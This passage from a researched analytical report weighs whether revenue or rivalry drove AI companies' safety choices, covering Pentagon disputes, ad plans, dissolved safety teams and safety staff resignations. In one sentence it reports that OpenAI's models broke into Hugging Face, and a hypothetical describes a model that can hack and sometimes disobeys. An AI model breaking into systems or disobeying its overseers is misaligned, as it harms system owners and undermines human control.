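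Amodei knew the refusal could be expensive. His statement lists the Pentagon's threats to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its restrictions. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), the company was still willing to negotiate but thought the Pentagon's latest contract wording had made almost no progress on either issue.

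The Pentagon carried out two of the threats. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's contractors and their partners to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Most legal experts thought the law didn't allow such a broad ban, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic said the formal order it received covered only work on defence contracts.

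*Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026) reports that the cancelled contract was worth $200 million. That is about 1% of the roughly $20 billion run-rate revenue that Gallagher cites for Anthropic that spring. The wider losses could have been much larger. When the company sued in March, its executives gave the court the following estimates, summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

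| What was at risk | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Immediate loss of more than $150 million a year |
| All recurring public-sector revenue expected in 2026 | More than $500 million a year, which might shrink or disappear |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | Deals worth about $180 million disrupted |
| Total revenue in 2026 | A reduction of "multiple billions of dollars" |

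Krishna Rao, the finance chief, added that the government's actions would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. More than 100 business customers had asked the company what the dispute meant for them. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were pausing projects with Anthropic.

The court estimates are probably high, because Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win an order against the government. They also date from after the refusal, while Amodei's motives depend on what he expected on 26 February. His statement shows that he expected at least to lose the contract and possibly to receive the label that frightened other customers.

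A company interested only in money would most likely have accepted the Pentagon's terms, or looked for vague wording that let both sides claim success. A company concerned only with its rivals would also have been tempted to accept, because xAI had just signed an agreement with the Pentagon and Google was close to one, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. Anthropic refused, leaving military work to competitors. Two days earlier, it had been unwilling to pause and let competitors get ahead.

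The refusal may also have had commercial motives. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and giving in might have driven away customers and employees who believed that. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a ban from military work could attract some investors and put off others. The article reported in June that a judge had let the blacklisting stand, yet Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion and its valuation had more than doubled since February. Amodei couldn't have counted on this result, so it is weak evidence about his reasons.

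The refusal and the change to the RSP are easier to reconcile if Anthropic will accept losses for its principles up to some limit. Losing the Pentagon's business would cost it a small share of its revenue, and a wider boycott might cost a few billion dollars. A pause lasting years could have ended its place among the leading developers. In his statement, Amodei mentions another of the smaller losses, several hundred million dollars of revenue that Anthropic gave up by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He had been more flexible about funding in a 2025 memo to staff, accepting the case for taking money from Gulf states despite his misgivings.

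The two decisions also concern different principles. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have made Anthropic directly complicit in uses it considered wrong. On pausing, Anthropic's leaders had come to believe that it would do little for safety if others carried on. Someone who sincerely held both views could have made both decisions in the same week without considering money.

### Military work at OpenAI and Google

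OpenAI changed its policy on military use long before it won a large military contract. Its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until 10 January 2024, when OpenAI removed those words in a general rewrite but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The news site The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules and that the old wording could have blocked useful national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

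In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. These deals fit a company opening a new market, but the contract is unlikely to have been an urgent financial reason for the new policy, because it came seventeen months after the policy change and was worth about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time. OpenAI may have expected much more military business later. Hours after Trump cut off Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

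Google made a similar change. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed these prohibitions on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained the new principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win.

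Google already sold cloud computing to the Pentagon and the Israeli government before the change, so the old pledge had not kept it out of all defence work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Google's contract was worth at most 0.1% of the $350 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, had in 2024. Anthropic won a contract of the same size even though, by Amodei's account, its agreements with the Pentagon had never included the two uses he later refused. Google therefore probably didn't have to drop its pledge to win its contract, though the Pentagon's demands in 2026 suggest that a restrictive policy later became much more costly.

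### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's turn to advertising has a clearer financial motive. In 2024 Altman called advertisements a "last resort". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription, and the test began on 9 February. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, while each answer costs OpenAI money. The company said advertising would help it offer more people access with fewer limits.

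Competition explains this decision less well. Google had long sold advertisements and was adding them to its AI search products, but OpenAI's plan gave a close competitor, Anthropic, a selling point. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials promising to keep Claude free of advertisements.

It is less clear that the change was a safety decision. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' conversations, and that it would not show advertisements to children or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health. If it keeps those promises, the advertisements will mainly annoy users. The risk is that a company paid for attention will gradually train its models to keep people talking or steer them towards a purchase. At least one OpenAI researcher resigned over this concern. Future changes to those promises would be better evidence of money affecting safety than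 the introduction of advertising.

### Policy changes after revenue shortfalls

The most direct evidence of financial pressure would be a company missing a revenue target and then weakening a safety policy. None of the reversals described here clearly fits that pattern. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast when it dropped the commitment to pause, and so was OpenAI's when it changed its military policy and when it introduced advertising.

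Google's reversal coincided most closely with bad financial news, but the coincidence is too weak to support a financial explanation. Google published its new principles on the day Alphabet reported quarterly cloud revenue below analysts' forecasts, and Google's managers would have known the figures beforehand. However, Alphabet was still very profitable, the shortfall was small, and a company needs more than a few days to rewrite its principles.

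Cases are scarce partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout these episodes and did not have to publish quarterly results, so they could have missed internal targets without outsiders knowing. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, investigators can compare its policy changes with regular financial reports. A test of OpenAI could come sooner. Its revenue levelled off in the autumn of 2026 while it was revising its safety framework, so comparing the next version with the current one could show whether it weakened any expensive requirements after a documented financial disappointment.

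## Safety teams that were dissolved or reorganised

A safety policy needs people to carry it out, so outsiders also watch what companies do with their safety staff. Since 2023, the press has often reported that companies have disbanded safety teams, but "disbanded" can mean that a company fired everyone or that the same people now do the same work under another manager.

### What to ask about a disbanded team

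An investigator first needs to know how many people did safety work before and after the change, including those in other departments, because a company saves wages by laying staff off but not by transferring them. Resignations also save money if the company leaves the posts empty.

A safety team's computing can cost more than its salaries. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on computing and has promised a fifth of it to safety research. That $1 billion would pay a thousand researchers $1 million each. The developer could keep its whole safety team and still save up to $1 billion a year by withholding the computing it promised.

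It also matters whether the team had any authority over releases, and who has that authority now. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Closing a team outside this process may make the advice worse, but it doesn't remove anyone's formal power to object.

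Changing who a safety team reports to costs and saves almost nothing, so the change alone is weak evidence about financial pressure. It can still weaken the team. For example, a safety chief who reports to the head of research and objects to one of that person's projects has to persuade them to delay it.

Finally, the company's other teams serve as a comparison group. If the company cut 5% of all jobs and 50% of safety jobs at the same time, a need to save money may explain why it made cuts, but not why it cut safety jobs at ten times the overall rate.

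### Job cuts at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people, just under 5% of its workforce. The team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 members in 2020, but Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in October 2022, leaving about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams.

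The layoffs, and any wish to save money behind them, account for only the team's last seven jobs. Microsoft had already shrunk the team by about three-quarters three months before it announced the layoffs. In leaked audio from an October meeting, a Microsoft vice-president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft made a profit of about $72 billion that financial year and could easily have paid seven people. Management had probably decided earlier that it could do without the team and used the layoffs to remove the rest of it.

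Meta was under more pressure from investors. Its annual revenue fell in 2022 for the first time, and its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called 2023 the "year of efficiency" and announced 10,000 job cuts, on top of 11,000 in November 2022. Business Insider reported that layoffs had left the Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as bias in Meta's models, "a shell of a team". It also reported that the team had little autonomy, so the layoffs didn't remove a strong check on releases.

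In November 2023 Meta split up what remained of its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The team had shrunk earlier, while Meta was trying to win back investors, and savings explain those layoffs well. By November Meta had won investors back, its quarterly profit was more than double that of a year earlier, and it could afford to rebuild the team. Splitting it up instead looks more like a shift towards generative AI, where Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

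Meta's later cuts affected risk review, which checks new features for privacy risks and other harms. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions. In October it cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that automation had reduced the need for manual work. It also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that week.

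Replacing reviewers with software saves wages and lets product teams launch sooner. Meta was spending roughly $70 billion that year on data centres and other equipment, and had reportedly offered individual AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Such spending can create pressure to save elsewhere, but Meta chose to spend the money this way. Most of these reviews concerned features of its social networks, so the cuts are only indirect evidence about how Meta tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

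### Three OpenAI teams

OpenAI announced no savings when it closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that one of the leaders, Jan Leike, had publicly criticised the company's priorities.

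OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI had promised a fifth of its 2023 capacity, so the promise should have become easier to keep as the company grew. If total capacity grew fivefold, that amount would be only 4% of the new total. But chips were scarce, and those reserved for Superalignment couldn't be used to train the next product or serve paying customers. The broken promise is good evidence that OpenAI gave other work priority. It doesn't show whether managers wanted the chips for revenue, for keeping ahead of Google, or for research they thought more useful.

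Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work) fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024 (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo had already left the company, so part of his count was presumably second-hand. He was describing resignations, not layoffs, and a company could leave those posts empty either to save money or because it no longer valued the work.

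OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Part of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage didn't say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI had closed a large funding round that month, so a cash shortage is unlikely to explain the team's closure.

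OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the transfers and called them routine reorganisation. Platformer says OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is a rather different job from designing technical controls. By that description, closing it was not a second loss of the research done by Superalignment, although some accounts call the team Superalignment's successor.

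Even at $1 million each, seven people would cost OpenAI $7 million a year, and it kept paying them. In the same month, it announced $110 billion of new investment.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cited ten current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT as competition from Google and Anthropic grew. Those who left over the change included a vice-president of research, an economist and Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on mental health. Since the change also affected people outside safety, it looks like a general shift from long-term work to the main product. ChatGPT is both OpenAI's main source of income and its main way of competing with rivals, so this evidence doesn't show whether the shift was due to financial pressure or competition.

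### The disputed closure of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and develops safeguards. It has often changed leaders. OpenAI reassigned its first head in July 2024, and his successor moved to other work in early 2025. At the time, a spokesperson said several teams shared the preparedness work.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head to lead the execution of its Preparedness Framework, including threat models, tests of dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The job went to Dylan Scandinaro.

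OpenAI changed who its safety teams report to in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* noted that this came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

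Several outlets repeated the story with a financial explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) cited the Financial Times as its source for the closure and wrote that OpenAI had described "staff cuts" as part of a "streamlining process" before its share offering. If OpenAI had said this, it would be unusually direct evidence of a link between the offering and a safety team.

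*OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, 龙's Chinese summary of the Financial Times' reporting, gives a different impression by attributing the remark about tidying up before a listing to an investor with a large stake in OpenAI, who was discussing the year's personnel changes in general. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, gave a safety reason instead, saying that more capable technology needed stronger safeguards, so the company had integrated research, safety and security more closely. The words "streamlining process" are therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motive until someone establishes who used them and about what.

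An OpenAI spokesperson rejected the central claim, telling Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, who was by then described as head of safety.

On 18 August Engadget changed its headline, added the denial and apologised for "the inaccurate information". It said it understood that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change to the team. The correction doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's version, since it cites only the company's statement and this understanding, which it doesn't attribute to a source. In response to the same denial, Constantin marked the account as disputed but left the original text in place. She admitted that she should have asked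 OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different risks and that Scandinaro no longer leads the whole effort. According to 龙, he now studies the safety of AI systems that improve themselves. Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The dispute is mostly about whether specialists who share a boss but no longer have a dedicated head still count as a team.

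Headcount therefore seems to have stayed about the same, and the team lost a layer of management. Nobody has reported a change in its computing budget. Formally, authority over releases also did not change. In May OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group has the power to recommend safeguards. Someone could still stop a launch, since OpenAI slowed the release of Astra about a week after the reported closure and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

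Other parts of OpenAI changed at the same time. The company had shut its video app Sora, and its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer were leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who said Brockman wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. That goal involves both revenue and competition, but it explains the chief revenue officer's departure better than the reorganisation of a team that tests for biological weapons.

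A cash shortage is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to disband its catastrophe team. According to 龙, the company's annualised revenue had risen from $24 billion to about $40 billion since the end of 2025, and it had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of employees' shares. Its share offering had already slipped to 2027. Managers may still have wanted to show investors a simpler organisation, although news of the team's closure was unlikely to reassure them.

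The change may also have followed the break-in by coincidence. 龙 counts nearly five reorganisations at OpenAI between January and mid-August. At that rate, a random 30-day period has about a 48% chance of containing at least one. If the break-in did prompt the change, managers may have acted out of concern for safety, having concluded that the old arrangement had failed.

### Separate teams and embedded staff

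Chen argued in his memo that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A specialist who works with the developers can object to a training method before they have spent months on it, while a separate team may first see the model when the launch date is already fixed. Biological and cyber risks also require different expertise, so it makes sense for different people to lead the work on each. Holmes raised the same possibility in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and said it didn't want to keep those researchers cloistered.

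Critics cited by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Its members' promotions may depend on a manager who wants to launch the product. They can also focus on the product's everyday problems and neglect the risk of rare disasters.

A separate team can also assess how risks combine. Suppose the cybersecurity lead accepts a model's hacking ability because the model usually follows instructions, while the alignment lead accepts its occasional disobedience because the model seems unable to do much damage. Each judgement may be reasonable alone, but together the two leads would approve a model that can hack and sometimes disobeys. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centred on a similar combination of hacking ability and long-range autonomy.

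Companies can place safety specialists in product teams and also give a small central group the power to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could fill that central role if it sees all the results and the company's leaders rarely overrule it. Dispersing specialists does make safety work harder for outsiders to track. They can count the members of a named team and notice when its head resigns, but they can't easily tell how much time a product engineer spends on safety.

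### Savings or changed priorities

| Event | What happened to the staff | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society (2022–2023) | Most moved, about seven lost their jobs | Changed priorities, completed during a cost-cutting round |
| Meta, Responsible AI layoffs (early 2023) | Many lost their jobs | Savings |
| Meta, Responsible AI split up (November 2023) | Most moved to generative AI | Changed priorities |
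| Meta, risk review (2025) | Some lost their jobs to automation | Savings and faster launches |
| OpenAI, Superalignment (2024) | Leaders resigned, others moved | Changed priorities, especially for computing power |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (2024) | Leader resigned, others moved | Probably changed priorities, on thin evidence |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (2026) | All seven moved | Changed priorities |
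| OpenAI, Preparedness (2026) | Head moved, specialists apparently stayed | A new structure, for reasons still unclear |

Meta's layoffs in early 2023 are the clearest case of financial pressure, because investors were demanding lower costs and Meta was cutting jobs across the company. Showing that the layoffs affected safety staff more than others would still require a breakdown by department, which Meta didn't publish.

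At OpenAI, two of the closures followed the resignation of a team's leaders. In both cases the company chose to close the team rather than replace them. It may have done so out of indifference, because it lacked suitable candidates, or because it believed the work belonged elsewhere. Closing a team for any of these reasons saves little money. If OpenAI did cut spending on safety, the savings would most likely appear in how it divided its computing power, and the broken promise to Superalignment is the only one of its four cases that provides public evidence of that division.

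## Reasons given by staff who leave

Some safety staff explain publicly why they resigned. Their accounts are better evidence of financial pressure than a release date, because they had access to meetings and documents that outsiders never see. But most of them didn't work closely with the finance department, and they don't always know why executives made the decisions they object to.

The table covers eight departures. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the others left OpenAI.

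| Who left, and their role | When | Main reasons given | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | Leadership: he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly near AGI | Said it was proud of its safety record |
| Jan Leike, head of alignment | May 2024 | Product focus, disputes with leadership, too little computing power | Altman agreed there was "a lot more to do" |
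| Miles Brundage, adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | Limits on publishing, a wish for independence | Offered to support his new work |
| Steven Adler, safety researcher | November 2024 (announced in January 2025) | Rivalry: a risky race to AGI | None known |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research | February 2026 | Unspecified "pressures", personal plans | Thanked him, but said he wasn't its head of safety |
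| Zoë Hitzig, researcher | February 2026 | Money: the incentives that advertising creates | No immediate comment |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher on model training | September 2026 | Rivalry | No immediate comment, though two colleagues backed parts of his account |
| David Robinson, lead writer of safety reports | October 2026 | Culture, the pace of launches | Listed improvements to security, testing and monitoring |

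### How few name money

Only Hitzig directly blamed the company's finances. She had spent two years at OpenAI, working partly on how to price its models, and resigned the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she accepts that AI is expensive to run and that advertising can keep it available to people who can't pay. She objects that the new business gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules".

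That is a forecast, since Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, just as Facebook didn't keep its early promises on privacy. She also suggests that OpenAI already tries to maximise daily use of ChatGPT, but she cites press reports for this rather than anything she saw at work.

Leike came closest after her, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't say whether OpenAI's leaders wanted those products for revenue or to stay ahead of rivals. Coxon pointed to competition, describing Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as Constantin (2026) reports in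 *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Press accounts of his essay mention the speed but no financial reason for it.

Mrinank Sharma (not the standards specialist of the same surname) gave the vaguest reason for leaving. In his resignation letter, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told colleagues that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen the same thing in himself and in society. His last day was three days before Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round and fifteen days before it dropped its commitment to pause. He mentions neither event in the letter, though a critic could easily assume that either one explains the pressures he described.

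Some staff leave for reasons unrelated to money or rivalry. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned on principle over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

When departing staff don't mention money, that is only weak evidence that money didn't matter, because researchers rarely attend the meetings where executives discuss cash. Suppose that a researcher who resigns over a decision mentions money 20% of the time if money drove the decision and 5% of the time if something else did. Mentioning money then multiplies the odds of a financial explanation by 4. Not mentioning it multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, which hardly changes them.

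### Weighing an insider's account

The most useful fact about a leaver is what their job allowed them to see. Leike ran the team that was asking for computing power, so he knew first-hand whether it got any. Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and could judge whether the schedule left time for careful work. Neither job necessarily let them see the company's accounts.

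Coxon's resignation post, which had more than 115 million views within days, does not prove that Anthropic cuts corners. He had worked there for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors (*Scoop*, 2026). He was worried about what would happen later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure, not fake.

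Specific claims are more useful than descriptions of a mood because they are easier to check. Leike wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which an investigator could check against records of who used which chips. Robinson's statement that OpenAI's "culture is broken" is much harder to check. So is the remark by Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, that some of the past year's shifts had "unsettled" her, which Futurism quotes from her resignation message. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called the company reckless but offered few details. If the letter was right about the agreements, they may partly explain the lack of detail.

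People seldom invent statements that harm their own interests. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could have given him a reason to attack Anthropic alone, but he criticised both companies.

Two serving Anthropic employees also spoke against their apparent interest when the company was about to list its shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building dangerous AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This is the plainest mention of money by any serving employee, although he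 was describing the whole industry and also cited rivalry. However, CNN (2026) points out that AI executives have a financial incentive to exaggerate the power of their products, and a warning that AI could kill everyone does make it sound powerful. Admitting that the company skipped a particular test would not have that advertising value.

Agreement between leavers counts for more if they reached their views separately. Campbell's account adds little to Brundage's, because his exit prompted hers. Kokotajlo's and Brundage's accounts are more independent. In August 2024 Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish, according to Fortune. Two months later Brundage gave constraints on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving,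 as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports. He had probably heard Kokotajlo's complaint, but he was describing limits on his own work. The two accounts together make it likely that OpenAI restricted such research. A company might do that to protect a funding round, to keep ideas from rivals or to avoid embarrassment.

It also helps to compare what a person said at different times. Brundage wrote in 2019 that he had come to accept OpenAI's new profit-making arm after initially worrying about it, so he wasn't hostile to commerce from the start. When he left, he warned that a zero-sum attitude between countries makes "corner-cutting on safety" more likely. In March 2025 he criticised an OpenAI post on its approach to safety, arguing that it biased the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according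 to Fortune (2025). He was still raising safety concerns after he left, which makes it less likely that he invented them to explain his exit. Some observers linked his departure to OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round the same month and its plan to become a more conventional company. Brundage gave other reasons, and his account deserves more weight than the timing.

Companies' replies need the same scrutiny. Anthropic's correction about Mrinank Sharma's job is specific and useful, because some readers had thought he was in charge of all its safeguards. OpenAI responded to Robinson by listing measures, including more work with outside testers, and said it wouldn't let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. It didn't explain why it launches products so quickly.

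### People who say nothing, stay or move to a rival

Most people who leave never publicly explain why. Only a few of the AGI safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 published their reasons. Axios lists four more departures of senior safety and ethics staff from OpenAI by mid-August 2026, including the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left after less than a year. Outsiders know roughly when these people left but very little about their reasons.

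Staff who leave without giving a reason may be content or angry. William Saunders left OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why, but four months later he signed the open letter. Praise from departing staff can also mislead. Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-leader, voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but when he left six months later, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

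Any collection of resignations also leaves out the staff who stay. Some presumably think their company makes reasonable trade-offs. Others share the leavers' fears but believe they can do more good inside. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI research, as Nolan reports, and most of them kept their jobs. A resignation therefore reflects what a person will tolerate as much as how bad things are.

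Money can keep people quiet too. An employee with $5 million in shares may lose $1 million if a public accusation disrupts the company's stock market listing. This should make accusations rarer before a listing and more common after people have sold their shares, regardless of how the company behaves.

New jobs create the opposite bias. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* notes that Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so he soon stood to benefit professionally if people believed that OpenAI neglected safety. But a researcher who sincerely wanted more support for safety would also look for an employer that offered it. Campaigning can create a similar bias. Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions, and Hitzig used her essay to propose surcharges on business customers and independent control of users'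 data. Their aims gave them a reason to choose the most alarming facts, though that doesn't make those facts wrong.

Dismissals are even harder to interpret. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Without the personnel file, an outsider can't tell who is right.

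### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company. It also barred them from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper exposed these terms in a report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

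Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then obtained documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter that gave the departing employee 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Altman himself had signed company papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' shares, though he may not have read every clause. OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

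The dispute changes how to interpret older departures. Satisfied and furious employees had the same financial reason to say nothing, so silence from someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 is almost worthless as evidence. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his shares is stronger evidence for the same reason.

Staff who leave are now freer to speak. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company was removing them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities.

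But a person who is free to criticise a company may still have to keep its secrets. Mrinank Sharma wrote in a footnote to his letter that he had described the pressures at Anthropic in two internal documents. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented it. Those documents might show whether the pressures were financial, which outsiders can't tell from the word "pressures" alone.

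### What Leike and Robinson can establish

Leike's complaint is good evidence that OpenAI kept his team short of computing power. Someone from the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised share, and Fortune's later reporting supported this. In his reply, Altman conceded that the company had more to do and didn't dispute the shortage.

Leike didn't say why executives preferred to use the chips elsewhere. Even if they had given him a reason, they might have picked the one he was most likely to accept. To show financial pressure, an investigator would need evidence from the people who allocated the chips, such as a spreadsheet comparing the revenue from each use. Such records can sometimes become available when former staff testify under oath, because a court can order the company to produce them.

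Robinson's account also doesn't establish that financial pressure set the pace of OpenAI's launches. It shows that the person who led the company's safety reports thought the pace left too little room for care. OpenAI explains that pace as iterative deployment, in which it releases models, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson replies that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He may well be right that the method is dangerous, but it could be dangerous whether executives adopted it for money or because they believed in it.

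## Internal memos and "code red" declarations

A leaked memo can give executives' reasons for a decision in their own words, whereas safety staff who resign often have to guess at those reasons.

### Why a memo outweighs a press statement

An internal memo is better evidence than a statement to reporters, because a chief executive has more to lose by misleading staff. Reporters can't see inside the company, so a false statement to them often goes undetected. Employees act on what they read, so an invented threat would send hundreds of people to work on the wrong problem, and many of them know enough to notice. A memo is even better evidence if the company uses it to move people or computing power between projects, because the company then gives up some of the work they were doing before.

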